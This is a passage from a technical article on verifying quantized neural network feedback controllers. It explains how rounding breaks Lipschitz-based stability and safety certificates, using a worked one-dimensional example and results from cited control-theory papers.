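# Certifying quantized neural network controllers: why Lipschitz bounds fail and what can still be guaranteed

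## Feedback loops, learned policies and where quantization enters

A feedback controller measures a physical system, computes an action from the measurement, applies the action and repeats, often many times a second. Thermostats, autopilots and walking robots all work this way. For most of the history of control engineering, the computation was a formula short enough to write on a page. More recently, engineers have also trained neural networks to do it, usually by reinforcement learning, in which a program repeatedly runs the network in a simulator and adjusts it by trial and error to collect more reward. Small machines often lack the time, memory or energy to run such a network at full precision, so their builders quantize it, which means rounding its numbers to a short list of allowed values. Rounding also makes a continuous controller discontinuous, because the action now stays constant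 over a patch of measurements and then jumps, whereas many standard proofs that a controller is safe assume that there are no jumps.

### Plant, policy and disturbance

Control engineers call the physical system the *plant*. The *policy*, or controller, is the function that maps a measurement or state to a control action; here it is a neural network. Connect the two, so that each action affects the next measurement, and the result is the *closed loop*. For a linear plant that moves in discrete time steps it reads

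x⁺ = Ax + Bu + Ew,  y = Cx + Dw,  u = π(y)

where x is the state now (positions and velocities, for a robot), x⁺ the state one step later, y the measurement, u the action and π the policy. The matrices A to E describe the plant and its sensors. That leaves w, the *disturbance*: gusts, sensor error, whatever pushes on the loop from outside.

In *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation*, Wang, Weng and Daniel (2019) set out to certify the same loop, apart from an extra term for modelling error. They restrict only the maximum size of w, which holds at every step indefinitely. An adversary may choose any w within that limit.

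With that much freedom in w, simulation is a poor guide to the worst case. Wang and colleagues trained a policy to balance a pole on a simulated cart and fed it random disturbances for a million steps. Measured in units of 0.014 degrees, the pole's deviation had a standard deviation of 1.1 and never exceeded 5.2. They then computed a sequence of 2,500 disturbances, no larger than the random ones but timed to excite the loop's resonance. This drove the deviation to 31.4, so a safety limit based on the random run would have been too low by a factor of six.

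A *certificate* closes that gap. It is a mathematical object, usually a function or a set of states, whose checked conditions prove a property of every trajectory it covers, including those never simulated. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes it as a sufficient proof, meaning that if a function with the required properties exists, the system meets its specification. Such methods are *sound* because they never declare an unsafe system safe, but the search for a certificate may fail even when the system is safe. The proof applies to the model, so the guarantee no longer holds if the real plant departs from the equations by more than the certificate allows for.

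### What there is to prove

For safety the central notion is the *invariant set*, a set S of states that no trajectory starting inside it ever leaves. Writing F(x, w) for one step of the closed loop, the condition is

F(x, w) ∈ S  for every x in S and every allowed w.

The condition covers only one step, but induction extends it to all later steps. If S contains all the starting states and no unsafe ones, the loop is safe for as long as it runs.

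Stability concerns the target instead, by convention the state x = 0. *Asymptotic stability* means that trajectories that start near an equilibrium stay near it and converge to it:

xₜ → 0  as t → ∞.

*Practical stability* asks for less. Trajectories must enter a small region around the target and stay there, without having to converge to the target itself. For a region of radius ε, that means

|xₜ| ≤ ε  for all t ≥ T, for some finite time T.

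The weaker notion matters here because Delchamps (1990) proved, in *Stabilizing a linear system with quantized state feedback*, that no control strategy can make every trajectory of an unstable linear plant converge to zero when the measurements are quantized.

Most proofs of stability or safety use a Lyapunov function or a barrier function, and *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022) surveys both. A *Lyapunov function* is a function of the state that decreases along trajectories, as energy does in a system with friction, and so proves stability. A *barrier function* is a function of the state whose sign separates the reachable states from the unsafe ones. The states on its safe side form an invariant set.

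### The quantizer

A uniform *quantizer* rounds a number to the nearest multiple of a fixed spacing Δ, its *step*:

Q(v) = Δ · round(v/Δ).

With a step of 0.2, for example, 0.35 becomes 0.4 and 0.07 becomes 0. Rounding to the nearest multiple never moves a number by more than half a step, so |Q(v) − v| ≤ Δ/2. Numbers exactly halfway between two levels need a convention, and *Switched control for quantized feedback systems* (Papadopoulos, Terraneo and colleagues, 2017) rounds them away from zero. Numbers between −Δ/2 and Δ/2, an interval called the *dead zone*, round to zero. When a controller's output before rounding falls in the dead zone, the controller does nothing, even though the state may not be at the target.

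Real quantizers also have a limited number of levels. An 8-bit quantizer has at most 256, and once the input passes the largest, the output stays at that level. This is called *saturation*, and the half-step error bound no longer holds there. *Quantized Output Feedback Stabilization of Switched Linear Systems* (2014) covers both cases in its definition of a quantizer. Up to some input size M, the error stays below a fixed bound, and beyond M, the output is large enough to show that the quantizer has saturated. In *Quantized Feedback Stabilization of Linear Systems*, Brockett and Liberzon (2000) consider a quantizer with only three levels, which they compare to a sensor that reports only whether a temperature is normal, too high or too low.

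Control theory has two common ways of saying how strongly a policy reacts to its input, and on a quantizer they come apart completely. The *Lipschitz constant* is the smallest L such that the output never changes by more than L times the change in the input:

|π(a) − π(b)| ≤ L · |a − b|  for all a and b.

The *gain* is the smallest g such that the size of the output is at most g times the size of the input:

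|π(a)| ≤ g · |a|  for all a.

The gain is the weaker of the two because it compares each input only with zero. With the same step of 0.2, the inputs 0.0999 and 0.1001 produce outputs of 0 and 0.2, so the output changes by a thousand times as much as the input. This ratio grows without limit as the two inputs approach 0.1 from opposite sides, so no finite L exists. The gain is only 2, which is reached at the edge of the dead zone, where an input of half a step produces an output of one whole step.

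### Where the rounding sits

"Quantized policy" covers several different things, and only some of them make the map from state to action jump.

Rounding only the weights does not make a network discontinuous. A network with coarse weights and real-valued activations (the numbers its neurons pass on) is still a chain of continuous operations. It computes a different function from the original network, perhaps a worse one, but that function has a finite Lipschitz constant, so the classical theory applies to it. Much of the work on large robot policies rounds only the weights. In *SACQ*, Lee and Han (2026) compressed GR00T N1.7, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, to 1.5 bits per weight in its language and action parts. The compressed model succeeded on 93.85% of trials in a suite of simulated manipulation tasks, against 94.10% for the 16-bit original.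 When they also rounded the activations to 8 bits, it succeeded on 93.55%. The two compressed models perform almost equally well, but rounding the activations introduces jumps that a proof has to account for.

(Floating-point numbers have gaps between them too, so at a fine enough scale every digital policy is a staircase. Analysts usually treat 16- and 32-bit floats as real numbers all the same. For integer networks the rounding is too coarse to ignore, and some verification methods model the integer arithmetic exactly.)

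Rounding the activations makes the policy jump because each neuron can then output only finitely many values, so the network can produce only finitely many actions. The action is constant on each *policy cell*, a region of the state space where none of the rounded values changes. A rounding error in an early layer passes through all the later layers, which may amplify it, so how much the action jumps is hard to determine from the size of the rounding step.

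Rounding is easier to analyze at the network's input and output than inside it. Sensor readings often arrive as integers from an analog-to-digital converter, and a policy that receives only rounded measurements is piecewise constant in the state, however precise its own arithmetic. But if the network behind the converter has Lipschitz constant L, a change of one level in one reading moves the action by at most L times the converter's step. If the network is continuous, rounding its output makes the action jump by one output step wherever the unrounded action crosses the midpoint between two levels. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that any digital implementation of a controller rounds both its input and its output.

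In the last case, the policy chooses from a discrete list of actions instead of rounding a continuous one. Many policies score every action on the list and take the highest. Even if the scores vary continuously with the state, the choice can jump where two actions tie for the highest score, and those actions may be as far apart as hard left and hard right. The robot policies RT-1, RT-2 and OpenVLA work from such a list, according to the survey *Physical AI* (2026). They divide each dimension of the action into 256 bins and predict a bin as a language model predicts a word. *Discrete Diffusion VLA* (2025) uses 256 bins for each of three translations and three rotations, plus an open-or-shut gripper, so its list of possible actions is finite but has more than 10¹⁴ entries.

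### Quantized policies in use

The need to quantize is strongest on the smallest machines. Liu, Viswanadha and colleagues (2025), in *Control of Microrobots with Reinforcement Learning under On-Device Compute Constraints*, ran a walking policy for a robot less than a centimetre long on a chip with a 5 MHz processor. Switching from floating point to 8-bit integers raised the rate from at most 5 actions a second to about 50. It also shrank the network from 205 to 51 kilobytes, which matters on a chip with 64 kilobytes of memory. The walking was simulated on a computer wired to the chip.

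In *Rendering-Free Event Frame Simulation for Fast Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Robot Navigation*, Ou, Lopez and colleagues (2026) tested an 8-bit policy in real flight. The policy steered a 56-gram drone through three obstacle courses with all computation on board, and reached the goal in 14 of 17 flights. It chose an action 13.3 times a second, and the drone held each action until the next one arrived. Because of this holding, the action also changes in steps over time, but this effect is separate from rounding and does not change the map from measurement to action.

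Eight bits is a fairly fine grid. Kresse and Lampert (2025), in *Learning Quantized Continuous Controllers for Integer Hardware*, asked how much coarser it can get. They worked with five tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, in which a simulated body (a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker, a half cheetah, a four-legged ant, a humanoid) has to learn to move forward. They rounded the input, every weight, the activations after every hidden layer and the output, each time with a uniform quantizer that saturates:

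n = clip(round(v · q/s), n_min, n_max).

Here n is the stored integer, s is a scale that fixes the range, and q is the largest magnitude an integer can have at the given bit width, so the step is s/q. At 2 bits, the integers for weights are −2, −1, 0 and 1, so every weight in a layer takes one of four values.

Gradient descent trains a network by following the slope of its output with respect to its weights. This fails for a quantized network, whose output is a staircase with slope zero everywhere except at the jumps, where the slope is undefined. Kresse and Lampert used the usual remedy, the *straight-through estimator*. The network rounds on the forward pass as it will on the device, and on the backward pass the training program computes slopes as if the quantizer were the identity function. This works well in practice, but the slopes belong to a fictitious smooth network, so a bound on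 them would not be a Lipschitz constant of the policy that the device runs.

They then looked for the smallest network whose average return (total reward per episode) still matched full precision. They chose the bits per weight and activation first, then the number of neurons per hidden layer (originally 256), and finally the input bits. Outputs stayed at 8 bits. The table lists the selected networks. Its last two columns come from a follow-up paper, *Differentiable Weightless Controllers* (Kresse and Lampert, 2025), which compiles controllers to logic circuits and uses these networks as a baseline.

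| Task | Neurons per hidden layer | Bits per weight and activation | Input bits | Median return, full precision | Median return, quantized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 16 | 3 | 4 | 6,200 | 6,000 |
| Walker2d | 128 | 2 | 3 | 5,000 | 4,700 |
| Ant | 64 | 2 | 3 | 5,600 | 4,700 |
| HalfCheetah | 256 | 3 | 8 | 11,500 | 10,500 |
| Hopper | 16 | 2 | 6 | 2,800 | 1,900 |

"Matched" here means that the mean over ten trained networks lies within one standard deviation of the full-precision mean. This test is lenient where training runs vary a lot. On Hopper the full-precision mean was 2,700 with a standard deviation of 700, so the quantized mean could be a quarter lower and still count as matched. The quantized networks have lower medians on all five tasks, slightly lower on Humanoid and about a third lower on Hopper. Getting this close with two or three bits is still remarkable, and the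 hardware benefit is large. On a small reprogrammable chip, the selected networks need between 0.2 and 243 microseconds per action.

When a fully quantized network performed worse than a full-precision one, coarse input quantization was generally the cause. Kresse and Lampert attribute this to a coarse first layer merging sensor states that call for different actions, which later layers cannot then tell apart.

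They also tested robustness by adding random Gaussian noise to the trained policies' measurements. At the higher noise levels, the quantized networks did as well as the full-precision ones or better. The authors suspect that rounding filters out small noise, and that a policy trained with jumps in its output learns to behave similarly in neighbouring bins. Both explanations are plausible, and the result is evidence against assuming that a discontinuous policy must be fragile. It does not certify robustness, because the noise was random and the score was averaged over episodes. The same kind of test missed the worst case by a factor of six on the cart and pole. The experiments were also all in simulation, and Kresse and Lampert note that real systems raise safety questions that expected reward does not capture.

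### A running example

One small loop will serve to compare the methods that follow. Its state is a single number x, with the target at zero:

x⁺ = 1.2x + u + w,  u = Q(−0.7x),  Δ = 0.2,  |w| ≤ 0.05.

Without control, the plant is unstable because its state grows by 20% at every step. The policy is a single neuron with weight −0.7 and a rounded output, and its quantizer never saturates. If x = 0.5, the neuron computes −0.35, the quantizer rounds this to −0.4, and the next state is 0.6 − 0.4 + w, which is between 0.15 and 0.25. Without rounding, it would be between 0.20 and 0.30.

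## How certificates use a Lipschitz constant, and which step a jump breaks

The policy in the running example changes its action wherever 0.7x crosses an odd multiple of 0.1. To the right of zero, the first change comes at x = 1/7, about 0.1429. Like the quantizer itself, the policy therefore has no finite Lipschitz constant. For two states a and b that lie a distance d apart on either side of the threshold,

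|π(a) − π(b)| / |a − b| = 0.2/d,

and this exceeds any proposed constant L as soon as d is below 0.2/L. A finer quantizer has smaller jumps, but the ratio still grows without limit, so a policy with a 16-bit output has no Lipschitz constant either.

Certificates use the Lipschitz constant to extend a check from finitely many states to all of them, to show that disturbances die out as they travel around the feedback loop, and to ensure that a differential equation has exactly one solution. Rounding harms these uses to different degrees.

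### Checking a condition on a grid

A Lyapunov condition has to hold at infinitely many states, and a computer can test only finitely many. A common way round this is to test a slightly stricter condition on a grid, with a margin large enough to cover the states in between. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, do this for loops with random disturbances. Their certificate is a function V of the state that they call a *reach-avoid supermartingale*. V is never negative. It is at most 1 at the starting states and at least λ at the unsafe ones, for some λ above 1. Until the loop reaches its target or V exceeds λ, V must fall on average by at least a fixed ε > 0 at every step:

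E[V(f(x, π(x), w))] ≤ V(x) − ε,

where f gives the next state and E averages over w. To reach an unsafe state, V would have to climb from 1 to λ although it tends to fall, and the probability of that is at most 1/λ. With λ = 100, the loop therefore reaches its target safely with probability at least 99%.

On the grid, the verifier tests

E[V(f(x̃, π(x̃), w))] < V(x̃) − τK,  with K = L_V(L_f(L_π + 1) + 1),

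at each grid point x̃. Here τ is the largest distance from any state to its nearest grid point, and L_V, L_f and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of V, the dynamics and the policy. The margin τK adds up the possible errors for a state x within τ of x̃:

1. After one time step, the two values of V differ by at most L_V times the distance between the two next states.
2. The next states differ by at most L_f times the combined distance |x − x̃| + |π(x) − π(x̃)|.
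3. The actions differ by at most L_π·|x − x̃|, so the combined distance is at most (1 + L_π)τ.
4. Before the time step, V(x) and V(x̃) differ by at most L_V·τ.

A jump breaks only the third inequality. If a rounding threshold lies between x and x̃, the actions differ by a whole quantizer step, no matter how small τ is. The 1/λ bound needs V to fall at every state outside the target, but it does not need a continuous policy. Žikelić and colleagues check the starting and unsafe states by bounding V alone, so a jump in the policy does not affect those checks. A quantized policy can therefore have a valid certificate of this kind that the grid test cannot confirm.

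(Žikelić and colleagues assume a continuous policy on a closed and bounded state space, and infer that it is Lipschitz. That does not follow in general. The square root is continuous between 0 and 1, but its slope has no bound near 0. For networks with the usual activation functions the conclusion is true anyway.)

To put numbers on this, take V(x) = |x| in the running example, and the worst disturbance in place of the average. Then L_V = 1 and L_f = 1.2. Without the quantizer L_π = 0.7, so K = 1.2 × 1.7 + 1 = 3.04. With the quantizer, the third inequality needs a replacement, and *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026), a theoretical study of imitation learning with rounded actions, derives one from the triangle inequality. If rounding moves an action by at most ε_q and the unrounded policy has Lipschitz constant L, the rounded actions at two states differ by at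 most 2ε_q + L times the distance between the states. In the running example ε_q is half a quantizer step, or 0.1, so the required margin becomes

1.2 × (τ + 0.7τ + 0.2) + τ = 3.04τ + 0.24.

| Grid distance τ | Margin without the quantizer | Margin with the quantizer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.304 | 0.544 |
| 0.01 | 0.030 | 0.270 |
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.243 |
| limit as τ → 0 | 0 | 0.24 |

The same offset limits the smoothness result in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*. In that result, a policy is smooth if its actions at any two states closer than some distance δ₀ differ by at most a tolerance ε′. The proof takes δ₀ = (ε′ − 2ε_q)/L, which is positive only if ε′ exceeds twice the rounding error ε_q.

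The certificate can still work far from the target, where |x| falls by more than the offset of 0.24 at each time step, but the offset limits how close to the target the certificate can reach. In the unrounded loop, |x| falls by at least 0.5|x| − 0.05, so finer grids extend the certified region inwards to |x| = 0.1, where the guaranteed fall reaches zero. In the quantized loop, |x| falls from every state beyond 1/7, whatever the disturbance. But between 0.43 and 0.71, where the policy outputs an action of size 0.4, the guaranteed fall shrinks from 0.26 to 0.21 as |x| grows. Because 0.21 is less than the offset, even an infinitely fine grid certifies the whole outer region only down to 0.71.

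Separate constants for the state and the action would help somewhat. The action enters the example with a factor of 1, not 1.2, so the offset drops to 0.2 and the certified region extends inwards to 0.43, which is still three times the true boundary. To get closer, a verifier has to use the locations of the thresholds and check each constant piece of the policy separately.

Current methods still rely on a Lipschitz constant. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) replaces a continuum of barrier conditions with finitely many grid conditions, each with its own margin. Two of the three margins depend only on the functions used to build the certificate. The third also depends on the closed-loop dynamics, and the proof assumes one Lipschitz constant for the whole class of policies.

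### Tighter constants

A smaller K permits a coarser grid, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so researchers have put much effort into shrinking K. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) focuses on V. To prove a success probability ρ, V must rise from 1 at the starting states to 1/(1 − ρ) at the unsafe ones. For ρ = 99.9999%, the upper value is a million, and a function that rises that much over a short distance has a huge Lipschitz constant. The paper takes the logarithm of all the conditions, which reduces the required rise to about 13.8.

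Badings and colleagues also tighten the bounds on the networks' Lipschitz constants. The standard bound multiplies one matrix norm per layer, as though the worst input for each layer always produced the worst input for the next. They make this bound less pessimistic by weighting each neuron by how strongly the later layers use it. They also use the fact that the common activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, is the average of x and |x|. The x part passes the signal through unchanged, so for that part they can multiply neighbouring matrices before taking the norm. For one example network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output, the standard bound is 10. Either refinement alone lowers it to 6, and both together lower it to 4.

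Using bound propagation to bound V over a whole grid cell gives a smaller gain. Bound propagation starts from bounds on a network's input and computes bounds on each layer's output in turn. Using it for V removes the last "+ 1" from K, which lowers K from 3.04 to 2.04 in the running example.

On a simulated pendulum, the older method could verify a success probability of only 80%, in 721 seconds on average. With the refinements combined, the verifier proved 99.9999% in 137 seconds. It also handled two systems with three state variables on which the older method ran out of time. With four variables, it proved 99.99% within 90 minutes, but only in five of ten runs.

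These refinements do not remove the problem with a quantizer. The margin in the running example would become 2.04τ + 0.24. The refinements lower the number that multiplies τ, but the jump adds L_V·L_f·Δ, which does not depend on τ. A flatter V lowers that term too, but no grid eliminates it. Badings and colleagues also assume that the policy is Lipschitz and that every activation function has constant 1. They note that the method extends easily to other Lipschitz activations, but rounding is not Lipschitz.

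### Small-gain arguments

In a small-gain argument, we follow a disturbance around the loop. It shifts the measurement, the policy responds, and the response moves the plant, which shifts the measurement again. If each pass around the loop shrinks the signal by some fixed factor, the total effect is finite.

Wang and colleagues state the argument as Lemma 1 of their paper, for a linear plant that is stable without control and starts at zero. Their plant includes a modelling error, which turns a signal α (a mixture of state, action and disturbance) into a signal δ that acts on the plant, with |δ| ≤ g_m·|α|. In this section |y| stands for the peak of a signal y over all time. G_yu is the largest factor by which the plant can amplify the peak of u on its way to y, and the other pairs of letters work the same way. Suppose that the policy has gain g_π for all measurements up to some size y_max.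 The lemma requires

β₁ = g_m·G_αδ < 1

β₂ = g_π·[G_yu + g_m·G_yδ·G_αu/(1 − β₁)] < 1

[G_yw + g_m·G_yδ·G_αw/(1 − β₁)]·w_max/(1 − β₂) ≤ y_max.

The first condition prevents the modelling error from sustaining itself. The second ensures that a signal shrinks each time it goes around the loop, even when the effect of the modelling error is included. The third keeps the measurement within the range where g_π is valid. If all three hold, no disturbance of size w_max or less pushes the measurement beyond y_max.

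Without a modelling error, the main step of the proof is short:

|y| ≤ G_yu·|u| + G_yw·|w| ≤ g_π·G_yu·|y| + G_yw·|w|,

and therefore

|y| ≤ G_yw·w_max/(1 − g_π·G_yu).

This proof uses only the bound |u| ≤ g_π·|y| on the policy and never compares the actions at two different measurements. Wang and colleagues nevertheless write that the lemma needs a Lipschitz policy and so cannot cover quantized ones. Papers in this area often conflate gain bounds with Lipschitz bounds, which makes little difference for most continuous policies. The distinction matters for quantizers because a quantizer with a dead zone has a gain of 2 but no Lipschitz constant.

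Consider a stable variant of the running example:

x⁺ = 0.5x + Q(−0.2x) + w,

with the same quantizer and the same limit of 0.05 on w. A constant push of size 1 moves the state towards 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, so the plant's amplification is 2 for both the action and the disturbance. The policy's gain is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. One lap multiplies the signal by at most 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, which is below 1, so the proof goes through even though the policy jumps. The bound on the state is 2 × 0.05/(1 − 0.8) = 0.5.

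That bound is five times too large, because the gain of 0.4 occurs only at |x| = 0.5, where the dead zone ends. Closer to zero, the policy outputs 0, so its gain is 0. With g_π = 0 and y_max = 0.1, the third condition becomes 2 × 0.05 ≤ 0.1, which holds. The lemma then proves that the state never exceeds 0.1, which is the best possible bound.

The original running example is harder, because its plant is unstable without control and amplifies a constant push without limit. For such plants, Wang and colleagues split the policy into a linear part, which they add to the plant to stabilize it, and a *residual*, which is whatever remains. One of their two ways to choose the linear part is to take the policy's slope at zero. With a dead zone that slope is 0, which leaves the plant as unstable as before. The natural choice here is −0.7x, the unrounded action. The loop becomes

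x⁺ = 0.5x + r(x) + w,  r(x) = Q(−0.7x) + 0.7x.

The plant's amplification is 2 again. In the dead zone the quantizer outputs zero and the residual is 0.7x, so its gain is 0.7. The product is 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, and the lemma does not apply. (The policy's total gain of 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 happens to be the same number, but the 2 there is the quantizer's gain.)

Choosing a different linear part does not help. If it is −kx, the residual has a gain of at least k. The stabilized plant has a gain of 1/(k − 0.2) for k between 0.2 and 1.2, and 1/(2.2 − k) for k between 1.2 and 2.2, so the product of the two gains exceeds 1 in both ranges. The lemma cannot apply here, because its conclusion, a finite gain from w to x, is false. With a finite gain, a tiny disturbance would cause only a tiny deviation. But the plant runs uncontrolled in the dead zone, so a single disturbance of one millionth grows by 20% per time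 step and passes 1/7 after 66 steps.

However, the residual never exceeds 0.1, so a bound on its size can replace the bound on its gain. Wang and colleagues base their Theorem 1 on this idea, which gives invariant sets instead of a finite gain.

Some quantizers have no dead zone. With a step of 0.2 and levels at ±0.1, ±0.3 and so on, an input of 0.001 produces an output of 0.1, a hundred times as large, and the ratio grows without limit as the input approaches zero. Such a quantizer has no finite gain, so Lemma 1 fails even for a stable plant, since every range of measurements up to y_max includes zero. A policy that can only push left or right also has no finite gain, and neither does a network whose biases produce a nonzero action at zero. A bound of the form |u| ≤ g·|y| + c still holds. With this bound, the same proof gives a limit on |y| that stays above zero even when the disturbance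 vanishes.

### Solutions of differential equations

Many certificates describe the plant in continuous time, as ẋ = f(x, u), where ẋ is the rate of change of the state. Dawson and colleagues use this form in most of their survey. They assume f is locally Lipschitz in the state and the action. Given a control Lyapunov function, they guarantee stability under any Lipschitz policy that picks its actions from a permitted set.

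A continuous-time Lyapunov proof differentiates the Lyapunov function V along a solution of ẋ = f(x, π(x)), so this derivative has no meaning if no solution exists. If the right-hand side is locally Lipschitz, a classical theorem guarantees exactly one solution from each starting state, at least for a short time.

A small example shows how this happens. Let

ẋ = x + Q(−2x),

again with a quantizer step of 0.2. The first threshold is at x = 0.05. Just below it the policy outputs 0 and x rises at a rate of 0.05. At the threshold and just above it, the policy outputs −0.2 and x falls at a rate of 0.15. Both sides push the state towards the threshold, but it cannot rest there, since the rate at the threshold is −0.15 and not zero. It cannot move down either, because just below the threshold it would have to rise. No function of time satisfies the equation once the state has arrived at 0.05. If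 instead the two sides push away from a threshold, two different trajectories can leave the same state, and uniqueness fails. Mathematicians repair such equations with generalised notions of solution, at the price of new kinds of motion along the threshold.

Rounding can also break the survey's guarantee more directly. Dawson and colleagues describe controllers that solve a small optimization problem at every moment to find either the smallest permitted action or the one closest to a reference policy's action. The smallest permitted action typically lies on the edge of the permitted set, so rounding can push it outside.

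In discrete time, solutions exist even when the policy jumps, because the equation x⁺ = 1.2x + Q(−0.7x) + w gives exactly one next state for each x and w. Digital controllers also hold each action until the next one arrives, so between updates the plant follows an ordinary differential equation with a constant input, and only the plant's own dynamics have to be Lipschitz. Missing solutions are therefore an artefact of models that treat a digital policy as though it acted continuously.

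### Slopes that come out as zero

A wrong finite Lipschitz constant is more dangerous than an infinite one, because the method returns a meaningless certificate instead of visibly failing. This mistake is easy to make with quantized policies, since their slope is zero almost everywhere.

Jin and Lavaei (2018), in *Stability-Certified Reinforcement Learning*, use bounds on a policy's slopes to certify stability. They start from a plant that is stable without the learned policy, and assume lower and upper bounds on every partial derivative of the policy, which is how fast one action changes with one measurement. These bounds contain more information than a single Lipschitz constant. In one of their examples, the first output depends only on the first input, with a slope between −0.1 and 0.6, and the second only on the second input, with a slope between −1 and 1. A Lipschitz constant of 1 covers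 both but omits the narrower range and the fact that each output depends on only one input. Jin and Lavaei put the slope bounds into a matrix inequality that a standard solver can check. If it has a solution, the total energy of the measurements is at most a fixed multiple of the energy of the exploration noise that the learning algorithm adds to the actions. They tested the method on flight formation and power-grid frequency control.

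The proof writes the difference between two actions as a sum of slopes times differences in the measurements:

π(a) − π(b) = s₁·(a₁ − b₁) + … + sₙ·(aₙ − bₙ),

where each s lies within its bounds. Jin and Lavaei extend this from smooth functions to continuous ones with kinks, such as ReLU. It cannot extend to jumps. On either side of a rounding threshold all the slopes are zero, so the right-hand side would be zero, yet the actions differ by a whole quantizer step. The theorem also assumes that the closed loop has a solution for every exploration signal. They call this a generic property of any acceptable physical model, but a continuous-time loop with a quantizer may not have it.

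Suppose someone overlooks the restriction to continuous policies and enters the slopes a program measures into the matrix inequality. Take the plant ẋ = −x + u with the policy u = Q(10x). All measured slopes are zero, so the matrix inequality describes a plant that receives a constant action of zero. That plant is stable, and the test succeeds. But at x = 1 the policy outputs 10, and the state grows at a rate of 9. The state grows without bound once a disturbance pushes it past 0.01.

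The framework that Jin and Lavaei build on can also handle quantizers through *sector bounds*. A sector bound confines a function's graph between two lines through the origin. The quantizer with a dead zone lies between the lines of slope 0 and slope 2. Like the gain in Lemma 1, a sector bound compares each input only with zero, so a proof based on it does not require continuity. However, it is cruder than a slope bound, and Jin and Lavaei developed their constraint to avoid that imprecision.

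Estimating the Lipschitz constant by sampling is no safer than differentiating the policy. For the running example, one could draw 10,000 pairs of states a millionth apart and keep the largest ratio. The thresholds are 0.286 apart, so a pair straddles one with a probability of 3.5 in a million. About 97 times out of 100, no pair straddles a threshold and the estimate is 0. Otherwise it is 200,000. Even for a continuous policy, a sampled constant is only a lower bound, while a proof needs an upper bound. Wang and colleagues sampled the constant for their Lemma 1 baseline on the cart and pole, and they acknowledge that the baseline is therefore not strictly a safety certificate. Although underestimating the constant makes the baseline's conditions easier to meet, they held only for measurement errors up to 0.014 degrees.

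A constant of zero also produces a false certificate on the grid. With L_π = 0, the formula of Žikelić and colleagues gives K = 2.2 for the running example, less than the 3.04 for the unrounded policy. Grid points at 0.15, 0.21, 0.27 and so on, with their mirror images below zero, put every state with |x| ≥ 0.12 within τ = 0.03 of a point. The margin is 2.2 × 0.03 = 0.066. At x̃ = 0.15 the policy outputs −0.2 and the next state is −0.02 + w, so |x| falls by at least 0.08. This exceeds the margin, so the point passes, as do all the others. The verifier then certifies that |x| shrinks from every state with |x| ≥ 0.12. But at x = 0.13 the policy is in its dead zone and outputs 0, so |x| can grow to 0.206.

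Using the unrounded network's constant, L_π = 0.7, does not prevent this. The margin is larger, but a grid with τ = 0.02, again starting at 0.15, reduces it to 0.061. Every grid point passes again. The resulting claim covers all states beyond 0.13, but it is false at 0.135. With the correct offset of 0.24, the point at 0.15 fails on both grids.

This second mistake is easy to make because training software holds a full-precision copy of the network, and the standard tools compute that copy's constant without raising an error. *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* (2025), for example, infers a policy's constant from its layers, assuming that each activation function has constant 1. If the deployed network rounds only its weights, the calculation remains sound as long as it uses the rounded weights. If the network also rounds its activations or its output, the constant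 is for a function that the device never computes.

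## What rounding does to the behaviour of the loop

Some guarantees that hold for an unrounded policy are false for the rounded one, so no better proof can restore them. Asymptotic stability is the main case. Set the disturbance in the running example to zero. With the unrounded action −0.7x, the next state is 0.5x, so the state halves at every step and converges to zero. The rounded policy outputs 0 whenever |x| is below 1/7, and the state then grows by 20% per step until it leaves the dead zone. From x = 0.05 the trajectory runs

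0.050, 0.060, 0.072, 0.086, 0.104, 0.124, 0.149, −0.021, −0.025, …

The state first exceeds 1/7 at 0.149, where the policy outputs −0.2. This action overshoots zero and leaves the state at −0.021. The state then grows in the negative direction for eleven steps, to −0.155, where an action of +0.2 sends it to 0.014, and it never settles.

Every trajectory still enters the interval |x| ≤ 0.171 and remains there, which is practical stability. From inside the dead zone, the state can reach at most 1.2 × 1/7, or about 0.171, before the policy acts, and the action then puts it between −0.029 and 0.006. Outside the dead zone, |x| falls by at least 0.11 at every step.

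The radius of 0.171 is 6/7 of the quantizer step. The radius shrinks in proportion to the step, because halving both the step and the starting state halves every later state. Stepan, Milton and Insperger (2017) saw the same dependence when they simulated an unstable system with a time delay. Their quantized loop oscillated with an amplitude set by the step, and when the step was small enough, the oscillation was practically indistinguishable from a stable equilibrium.

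### Why a better controller does not help

No choice of gain would make the state converge to zero from every start. The same limit applies to any controller, even one with unlimited memory and computing power, that picks its actions for this plant from a list whose smallest nonzero entry has size u_min. If the state converges to zero, then so do the actions, since u = x⁺ − 1.2x. The actions are therefore eventually all smaller in size than u_min, which means they are all 0. But with an action of 0 the state grows by 20% per step, so it can converge only by landing on zero exactly. In the running example, x = 1/6 does this, because 1.2/6 − 0.2 = 0. With evenly spaced levels, only countably many starting states can reach zero, so a start drawn at random has probability zero of being one of them.

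Delchamps studied the opposite arrangement, in which the sensor rounds and the controller may apply any real number as its action. With a dead zone in the sensor, a similar argument applies:

1. If the state converges to zero, the readings are all zero from some time on.
2. Two starting states that produce the same readings for ever also receive the same actions, because the controller cannot tell them apart.
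3. The distance between them then grows by the plant's own factor at every step, so at most one of them can converge.

There are only countably many sequences of readings that end in zeros, hence only countably many starting states that converge.

Delchamps also found that, if the plant is not too unstable, some strategies bring the state arbitrarily close to zero and keep it there for a long time. They can do so because a controller with memory can get more information from a series of readings than from one. It can push the state towards a rounding threshold and use the next reading to determine which side the state landed on, which locates it more finely than the sensor's step. Ordinary linear feedback of the rounded measurements does not combine readings in this way, and Delchamps found that it makes the loop behave chaotically.

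### Cycles and chaos

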